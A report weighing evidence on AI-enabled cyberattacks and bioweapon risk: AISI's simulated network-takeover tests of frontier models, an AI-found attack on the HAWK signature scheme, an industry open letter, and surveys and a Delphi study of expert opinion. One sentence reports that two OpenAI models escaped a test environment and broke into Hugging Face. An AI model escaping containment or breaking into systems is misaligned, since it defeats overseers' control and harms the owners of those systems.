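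In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the increase could be due to chance. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had always failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview. Anthropic had predicted in April that other developers would soon catch up, and at least one did so within weeks.

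AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* places these results in a longer trend. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the faster trend. The exact pace is uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests were too easy to show how good it was.

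### HAWK, a claim that its targets confirmed

One of Anthropic's later claims got a more demanding check from people who would have preferred it to be wrong. The claim concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was designed to withstand even attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates that NIST, the US standards institute, was still considering.

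On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing charges. Its supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

Cryptographers measure strength by the number of steps an attacker needs. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a practice target, the expected number fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program should recover a working key in under four hours on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The versions meant for real use are still far too strong for any attacker to break. The estimate for the smaller of these, HAWK-512, fell from 2¹⁵⁰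 to 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. About five hours after the public announcement, an outside cryptographer replied that the result held up, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The next day the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored HAWK's security but made it uncompetitive.

The designers had put years of work into the scheme, so their agreement is stronger evidence than praise from one of Anthropic's business partners. But in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. He thought finding the right direction was harder than taking the last step. A person also reached similar results later that week. If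 that work was independent, the AI's lead over human experts was smaller than the two years of failed attacks suggest.

HAWK is also an unusually easy case to check, because Anthropic published code that anyone could run. On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run that attack in full because it would take too much data and computing, and two of Anthropic's own researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the result. The attack on HAWK endangered nobody, since no one had put HAWK into use. It is strong evidence that the model can do expert work in cryptography, but criminals who rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software have little use for that skill.

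### The August letter

*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter OpenAI published on 27 August, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months". Its signatories named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

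The letter had 116 signatories at launch, according to OODA Loop, and more than 150 by early September, according to TechInformed. They addressed their requests to four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as urgently as it would a live incident, fix its worst weaknesses and replace systems that it cannot secure.
- Security and technology companies should test their products against the strongest AI models and help hospitals, utilities and similar operators to use AI in defence.
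- Governments should share intelligence, pay for the defence of essential services and widen access to defensive AI.
- AI developers should provide access to their models, money, training and practical help.

Axios noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* that the letter's signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. Anthropic, by contrast, had put a dollar figure on its help in April. The signatories also did not ask AI developers to delay a model or submit it to an outside audit.

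Organisations signed this letter, whereas individuals signed the one on DNA screening. OpenAI approves each submission and lists only the organisation's name. A company's signature shows that someone with authority thought the letter worth signing, but not whether its security researchers agree. The table groups 27 of the signatories by main business, using names from press coverage and company announcements. Several, such as Google and Microsoft, would fit more than one row.

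| Main business | Signatories | What they could gain if others did as the letter asks |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and model hosting | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, Hugging Face | Customers for defensive AI, some with public money |
| Security products | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point, Cloudflare, Okta, Sophos | More sales of protection |
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, Adobe, SAP | Customers replacing old systems |
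| Chips, computers and networks | AMD, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Deutsche Telekom | Customers replacing old equipment |
| Banking and payments | Capital One, Citigroup, Mastercard, Visa | Fewer losses from attacks |
| Non-profit security work | Center for Internet Security | Possibly more public funding |

Most of the security vendors on the list already sell AI products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, told SiliconANGLE that an AI developer giving this warning while releasing stronger models was "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Viakoo also sells protection against attacks. The banks are the most informative signatories, because they mainly buy security and have less reason to exaggerate the need for it. But they gave up nothing by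 signing, so their signatures are only modest evidence of how worried they are.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Governments had already given a similar warning. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in June the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said of the changes AI was bringing to cyber operations, "The timeline is not years, it is months". These agencies do not sell AI models, although they do have an interest in protecting their budgets.

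Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who wrote the current standard for encrypting web traffic, reached a gloomier conclusion than the companies did. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), a draft dated a month before the August letter, he judged that attackers have the advantage, and may keep it for some time, because flaws take time to fix everywhere. A defender who finds a flaw with AI must write a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker with a similar model is likely to find the same flaw and can use it at once. Restricting the best models doesn't solve this, because people can already download capable models and run them without safeguards.

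AI may help defenders because they can use the same tools first. Mozilla reported that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued that software contains a finite number of defects, so developers will eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the long run, but he doesn't consider Firefox typical because Mozilla had early access to the model. AI could also help developers rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaws. One company used an Anthropic model to port a large program in less than two weeks. Rescorla leaves open whether such rewrites make software safer, because people can't easily review that much new code.

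Security experts argued the case for defenders in a June open letter against a US ban on Anthropic's most advanced models. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security consultancy, on why safeguards can hurt defenders. Defenders need to ask a model to find a flaw, fix it and write a test that proves the fix works. Attackers can use much the same answers, so a model that refuses to give them is less useful to both groups.

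Money may matter as much as skill. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. At Anthropic's listed prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many of them the model wrote. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, concluded that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. A large bank can probably afford that, but a small water utility probably can't. Gallagher added that repairs to industrial equipment are "glacial" even when the operator knows about the flaw.

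The August signatories wrote of a "defenders' window", a period in which AI gives defenders the chance to get ahead. Rescorla and Gallagher doubt that defenders can fix things fast enough to use it. This outside view is more pessimistic than the companies' own, which counts against the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell products. Rescorla, much like the signatories, wants governments to help secure critical systems and widely used open-source software. Schneier and Lie go further and call for independent audits and compulsory disclosure of how well the models perform, which would put duties on the AI developers themselves.

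### The forecast since August

The August forecast is hard to check because the signatories gave no number of attacks, no baseline and no end date for "the coming months". Some of the accompanying evidence also predates the letter. On 18 August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers of a type found in water systems. CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity products, found that in the first half of 2026 attackers began using 88% of newly published exploits within 48 hours. Both suggest that the problem was growing, but neither shows what happened after the letter.

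The forecast depends partly on how soon models that anyone can download become strong at hacking. According to The Decoder, AISI found that these models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on simulated network attacks, and less far behind on shorter tasks. If a seven-month gap held, a downloadable model as capable as the original Mythos Preview would have appeared around November. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the recent jump.

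The FBI's November warning about autonomous AI tools is consistent with the forecast, but also with a much slower rise. It is still unclear whether attacks have become "far more widespread" since August. To find out, investigators would need to count AI-enabled attacks the same way before and after the letter. That would be difficult because a script written by a model can look just like one written by a person.

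## Surveys of AI researchers in companies and universities

When asked directly in surveys, most AI researchers say that misuse of AI concerns them. It is much less clear whether researchers in companies are more worried than those in universities. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to give separate results for the two groups on the same question about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such results would be the most direct evidence of whether a financial stake changes what people say about these risks. The closest substitutes are surveys conducted for other purposes.

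Most respondents to these surveys build or study AI, and probably few have worked in a virology laboratory or defended a network. According to MIT Sloan, specialists in AI risk put AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks among the five most likely sources of severe harm. The survey answers show whether this concern extends beyond those specialists.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024. The team, at University College London (UCL), collected 43,325 papers on AI posted to a public archive since 2020. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

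Of those authors, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed responses from the 4,260 who finished and ticked the consent box. The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started; counting only the analysed responses gives 4.3%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some respondents selected themselves.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that 77% of its survey respondents worked at universities and research organisations and the other 23% in industry or government. Its description of the sample does not separate industry from government. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The survey was only in English. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, paid for the work, so the survey team had no obvious financial stake in the answers.

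### Where misuse ranked

Respondents saw a list of ways AI could harm people's lives and ticked the ones they agreed with. According to Tech Brew (2025), cybercrime came third (59%), after disinformation (77%) and the use of data without consent (65%), while 47% ticked reduced social contact.

The team took the list from a 2023 survey of the British public, who chose the same top three. The two groups are only roughly comparable, because one was British and the other international. The researchers were much more positive about AI overall. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, so their worry about cybercrime doesn't seem to be part of a general pessimism about AI.

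The worry also extends beyond companies. Even if every respondent outside the universities ticked cybercrime, at least 47% of university respondents must have ticked it too for the total to reach 59%. This is decent evidence that many researchers outside companies accept the weakest claim, that AI could help attackers. It reveals little about how much harm they expect, since ticking a box takes almost no effort and respondents could tick several.

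O'Donovan and colleagues report no figure for biological weapons. The list came from a survey about everyday life, where engineered viruses would have been out of place.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 1.2%, about 45 people, named security, and 0.9% named fraud. None of the team's categories was about biological weapons.

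Some respondents who wrote about malicious use may have had hacking or pathogens in mind, but there is no way to tell how many. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, found in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who mentioned misuse gave specific cases. One answer in the malicious-use category listed "profit-hungry corporations" among the culprits.

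The 59% and 1.2% figures are compatible, because a researcher can be sure that AI will help criminals and still worry more about losing a job to it. But the gap shows how much a survey's result depends on whether the question mentions the danger or respondents have to bring it up themselves.

The UCL team gave most prominence to a different number, the 3% who named existential risk as their main worry. Existential risk means a threat to humanity's survival, so that figure doesn't measure how many researchers expect AI-assisted ransomware in hospitals or an engineered outbreak that kills thousands.

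### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did ask about engineered viruses. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working email addresses, responded.

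About half of the respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, AI "lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)", and 73% thought this deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. It tied for third with authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, behind false information (86%) and manipulation of public opinion (79%).

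The 73% figure is the best evidence that AI researchers in general share the worry about biology, but the "powerful tools" in the question could also include hacking software, and no other scenario dealt with cyberattacks. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents may find a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and their data don't show which.

The answers are also three years old. As a group, the respondents saw at least an even chance that within ten years AI would be able to find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source program. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was finding many such flaws. Researchers surveyed today might be more worried about cyberattacks, or they might have grown used to them.

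### Criticism of the 2023 survey, and the reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in the article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them had an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about human extinction included no explanation of how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation and suspected that other busy, senior people had done the same.

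Critics also objected to the funding of AI Impacts, which ran the survey. It has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to these and other complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so worried people had little reason to reply more often than others. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both overall and among people who had hardly thought about the subject. She wrote that funding for this kind of work was easy to find, so there was little incentive to please any one funder.

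Mitchell was right that senior people replied less often. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59% of those who did respond gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same as the 58% of all respondents, so their lower response rate probably made little difference to the result.

Most of this dispute is about extinction, and it does little to undermine the item on engineered viruses. According to AI Impacts, the people who rated that item did so before any question had mentioned extinction, so the extinction questions can't have made their ratings more pessimistic. But Van Erven's complaint about vagueness applies, because the item doesn't specify the kind of attacker or the level of harm.

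Grace and the UCL team have also criticised each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of about 4% and that the team reported no check on how non-respondents differed from respondents. Her point is fair and matters for comparing employers, because her own check found that company researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

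### Answers by employer

In the 2023 survey, the median probability given for human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% among both company and university researchers. Grace and colleagues did not publish separate results for the two groups on the question about engineered viruses. They have released the anonymised answers, so others could calculate those results if the file includes each respondent's type of employer.

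O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, the opposite of what one would expect if company staff generally exaggerated the danger to sell products. Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry. The team reports no difference between sectors on malicious use. At most about 850 of the written answers came from companies. A sample of that size could detect a gap of roughly three percentage points, so a large difference would probably have shown up.

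The widest gap is in a Pew Research Center survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

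| Question | Companies | Universities | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI firms should train only on work whose creators have given permission | 43% | 47% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Hype is the main worry | 7% | 4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Jobs are the main worry | 9% | 7% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
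| Median chance of extinction or similar disaster | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 12.75% | 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| Concern about cyberattacks | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Concern about biological misuse | Not reported | Not reported | – |

Pew asked about trust in AI companies, so the company researchers were partly rating their own employers. Loyalty or self-interest could explain the 21-point gap, but so could inside knowledge of how careful the companies are. Someone who distrusts AI companies might think their models are dangerous or their warnings are dishonest, so the gap doesn't predict what either group would say about attackers.

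The employer columns also don't reliably show who has a stake. A researcher listed under "company" may write stock-control software for a supermarket, and some professors have ties to AI developers.

### Other recent surveys

Other recent work helps explain why the two groups might differ, but none of it compares their views on cyber or biological misuse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and grouped them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. If company staff hear more about safety at work than academics do, they could be more worried for reasons unrelated to money.

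*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found something similar. Participants from the leading AI companies described fast progress they had seen first-hand, and one said the company's leaders raised the risks themselves. Academics described a culture of scepticism that grew out of decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, but the same attitudes could affect how people judge a warning about bioweapons.

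These interviews seem to conflict with the UCL finding that company researchers think the public worries too much. This may be because the UCL team counted any business that employs an AI researcher as a "firm", and only a few of those businesses build the most powerful models.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were still to come.

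### What a fair comparison would need

Both groups would have to answer the same precise question. For example, a survey could ask for the probability that, before 2031, someone without laboratory training uses AI to make a pathogen that kills at least 100 people. A similar question could cover AI-enabled attacks that close hospitals. Separate questions would cover present harm and remedies.

The surveyors would also need to know the response rate in each group. Suppose half the researchers in companies and half in universities are worried, and the surveyors invite 1,000 people from each group. In companies, 20% of the worried people reply but only 10% of the others do, which gives 100 worried respondents and 50 unworried ones. In universities, 15% of both the worried and the unworried reply. The results would then show that 67% of company researchers and 50% of university researchers are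 worried, although the two groups hold the same views.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers a Harvard audience gave to a version of Grace's extinction question before the event began. The median was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The wording and the date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are clearly not typical.

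All three large surveys used lists of published authors, which miss company researchers whose employers don't let them publish. Surveyors would need another way to find these people, preferably not through their employers, since staff may answer differently if they think a manager could see the results.

The survey would have to record shares, options, grants and consulting fees, at least in broad bands. Because so many staff at AI developers own shares, it would be especially useful to compare professors who hold shares with professors who don't. Former employees who have sold their shares would also be an especially useful comparison group.

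Analysts would then have to compare researchers who are similar in field, seniority and gender. A security researcher and a computer-vision researcher may disagree about cyberattacks because of what they study, and senior people may differ from students. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of the female experts. That gap was wider than the gap in trust between experts with different employers. If men made up more of the company sample, that alone could make company researchers look more optimistic.

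Access to information is harder to adjust for. Company staff may have used models that nobody outside has seen, so they could be more worried because they know more. A survey could show everyone the same test results and ask the questions before and after. If the groups' answers moved closer together, missing information was probably part of the disagreement.

About 400 survey respondents in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, though adjusting for field and seniority would take more. The UCL team got answers from nearly 1,000 people outside universities without paying anyone, but getting people to disclose how many shares they own would probably be harder.

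## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 AI risk experts

None of those surveys asked specialists in AI's dangers how likely a cyber or biological catastrophe was. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that included a similar question. A team from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the study with 272 experts between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, one of which combined cyberattacks with weapons of every kind. On average, those who rated that risk gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

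Very few of the experts worked for a leading AI developer, so the result is good evidence that serious worry about misuse extends well beyond those companies. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and it cannot be split into separate figures for cyber and biological risk.

### How the team found its experts

The team emailed conference attendees and published authors from a database and asked them to suggest colleagues. It also approached people through professional networks and posted an online self-nomination form. Experts qualified if they had at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, think tank or government AI agency, or if they had at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

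The team could track responses only from the people it emailed and the colleagues they suggested. Of those 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, presumably came through the form or the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations but did not respond.

A selection effect is therefore likely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried than others. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

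### One answer through three rounds

Each expert ticked the risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. Eighty-four experts rated "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm".

In September, each expert answered the question "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years, which MIT FutureTech published with its charts. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

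In October she sees how the other experts answered, without their names, and keeps her answer. In November she sees the updated results, with her own points already filled in. An AI-written summary introduces the other experts' comments, and in one of them an expert argues that cyberattacks already do enough damage to count as catastrophic. She is partly persuaded and moves ten points to the top level.

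| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Her first answer | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | 15 | 15 |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | 40 | 30 |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | 30 | 30 |
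| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | 10 | 20 |

The team also turns each answer into a severity score by multiplying each level's number by that level's share of the points and adding up the results, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. The researcher's change of mind raises her score from 3.25 to 3.45 and the average probability of catastrophe among the 84 experts by only about 0.12 percentage points.

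After reading the comments, one panellist changed their scores for the risk from competition between AI developers. Another kept their scores for overreliance on AI, writing "I stand by my prior estimates". Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

### The results for weapons and cyberattacks

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%. Only "dangerous capabilities" scored higher, at 21.5%. With pragmatic mitigations, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12%.

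Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief and did not ask which measures would work. One expert may have imagined compulsory DNA screening and another a few extra safety tests, so that drop doesn't measure what any particular remedy would achieve.

In a separate question, every expert could choose the three risks that most concerned them, whatever their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of experts included it in their top three. That is about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

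The answers also predate Mythos Preview, so some of the experts would probably give higher numbers for cyberattacks today.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined a catastrophe as harm at the fifth level in any of ten areas. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, power cuts across several countries, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a global loss of privacy. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equally bad values each life at $100,000. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing.

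The financial threshold is the most problematic one for cyberattacks. The team originally set it at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey said this was too low, and estimates of cybercrime losses already exceeded it. The team raised it to $100 billion, which left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss belongs to no level. The wording was also unclear about whether to consider one huge attack or add up five years of smaller ones.

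At least one panellist seems to have added up the damage from separate attacks. This expert took the catastrophic level to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and wrote that attacks involving AI already far exceeded it. On this reading, a catastrophe is close to certain and would look much like the present. Someone who pictured a single attack that blacked out several countries could reasonably put the probability at 1%, so the published mean averages answers to two different questions.

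The severity scores suggest that most experts did not add up losses in this way. The mean score for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49. If 21% of the points went to level 5, the rest must have averaged about 3.1, close to "substantial", which covers losses up to $100 million. Cybercrime costs at least $10 billion a year, so to choose that level, an expert who added up losses would have had to think that AI played almost no part in cybercrime.

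### Malware and pathogens in one category

The category covers malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines cyber and biological risk, so an expert who feared only ransomware could have given it the same 21% as one who feared only an engineered virus.

Saeri and colleagues published five comments on this category, which they chose partly to represent views that several experts held. Four are about hacking, and the fifth mentions biology only in the phrase "bio and chem tooling". This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that many of the 84 experts were thinking mainly about hacking. If so, the 21% is better evidence of concern about cyber-offence than about biological misuse.

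The "dangerous capabilities" category overlaps with this one. It covers harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is a criminal, an accident or an AI system acting against its users' wishes. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both categories. One expert counted deaths from AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine under "dangerous capabilities." Adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice.

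### How much the experts disagreed

The 95% interval around the 21.0% mean runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It estimates how much the mean could have varied if the team had recruited different experts of the same kind, and is not the range of the experts' answers.

The individual answers varied far more. For 84 answers to produce an interval that wide, their standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) must have been nearly 30 percentage points. Since no answer could be below zero, many must have been low and some very high. The median answer was therefore probably below 21%.

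A few experts could account for much of the mean. Suppose ten of the 84 put all 100 points on catastrophe because they thought losses had already passed the threshold. The other 74 would then need to average only about 10% to produce the published mean.

Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" over the chance of catastrophe. For some other questions, they counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority fell on the median itself. They did not apply this test to severity, because it doesn't suit answers that people spread over several levels. The study therefore doesn't show that the 272 experts agreed on a one-in-five chance, and 188 of them did not rate the severity of this risk.

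The format may also have raised the estimates. People who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, and a risk could reach the top level in any of ten areas of harm. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 5%, including exposure to toxic content and the possible mistreatment of AI systems. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the latter would cause no harm.

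The panel agreed more about who should act. For most risks, including misuse, it met the consensus test in assigning high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI. It assigned similarly high responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The signatories of the June letter on DNA screening, by contrast, asked nothing of AI developers.

### Employers and funding

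The team lists the type of employer for 227 experts. Of these, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, and only nine (4%) at companies developing the most advanced AI. If those nine were as likely as everyone else to declare expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, about three of them rated the risk. Even if all three had put 100 points on catastrophe, the mean for the other 81 experts would have been 18%, so company employees trying to advertise their models could not have produced this result.

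The study also can't show whether insiders and outsiders disagree, because it included so few company employees. Saeri and colleagues give no ratings by employer in the paper or its supplement, and MIT's online tool, *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts severity results by risk, scenario and level of harm, but not by employer. The team has published its data, so other researchers could look for a link between answers and employers, but only about three people would represent the staff of all the leading AI developers.

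Some panellists may have other financial stakes. Many of the paper's authors also served on the panel, and the authors include staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and of Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for managing AI risk. More than thirty authors describe themselves as "independent", but they could still own shares or do paid consulting. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could win customers with a particular rating, although a person's job can still affect what they believe.

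Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Two of its employees are among the authors, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of its staff joined the panel. Like the banks that signed the August letter, Commonwealth Bank has no obvious reason to exaggerate what AI can do. How the team recruited its experts probably affected the results more than the source of funding did.

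### How the press used the numbers

MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), cautioned against combining the probabilities into one overall figure because the categories overlap. Two days later, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reported "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI", which sounds like an overall figure. CFO Dive, a trade site for finance executives, also wrote that rogue or weaponised AI "poses 10% odds" of catastrophic harm. The experts had rated each risk separately, and the team used 10% only as a threshold for comparing the risks.

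The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities was 21%, but the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported that "One In Five" scientists think AI could develop such capabilities. A mean of 21% could come from a fifth of the experts being certain or from all of them answering 21%. An expert could also be sure that AI will have dangerous capabilities without expecting them to kill a million people. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or doing harm that "could kill millions", and gave the $100 billion alternative only later.

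The researchers encouraged some of the alarm. In the MIT press release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. But engineers in those industries can use equipment tests and accident records to estimate risk. The paper describes its percentages as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so they are poorly suited to comparison with a nuclear safety limit.

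In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* paired the study with what AI leaders had told its journalists in private. The journalists had asked "almost every AI architect and leader" which AI risk worried them most, and almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. Axios called this scenario plausible rather than likely. It then wrote that "the experts aren't hedging" and cited the panel's 12% figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, neither of which is an estimate for a pathogen.

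The private answers are still some evidence. An unnamed executive gets no public credit for sounding responsible, so the fear is more likely to be sincere than a line in a press release. But Axios did not report how many people it asked or who they were, and people who confide in journalists know that they may influence the coverage. The question was also about what worried them most, and an executive could name such a pandemic while thinking it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

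The Delphi panel was much less united than the AI leaders whose answers Axios described as "rare agreement among AI experts". Each panellist could choose three risks, but only 26.8% chose the weapons category, which covers far more than pathogens, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Even if nobody chose both, fewer than half of the panel picked either of the categories that most clearly include an engineered pathogen. The comparison is rough because Axios asked an open question and gave no numbers, but it suggests that AI leaders focus more on a pandemic than risk specialists outside the companies do, many of whom were more worried about concentrated power or disinformation.

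## Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic, tested against a laboratory trial

The Delphi panel rated malware and pathogens together, so its 21% can't be turned into a probability of an epidemic. In an earlier study, experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a written test.

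A model had already matched the team by the time those forecasts came out. Novices then used that model and others like it in a real laboratory for eight weeks, and on the main measure they did no better than novices who had only the internet. Most of the experts had expected AI to pass the test about five years later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

### The forecast

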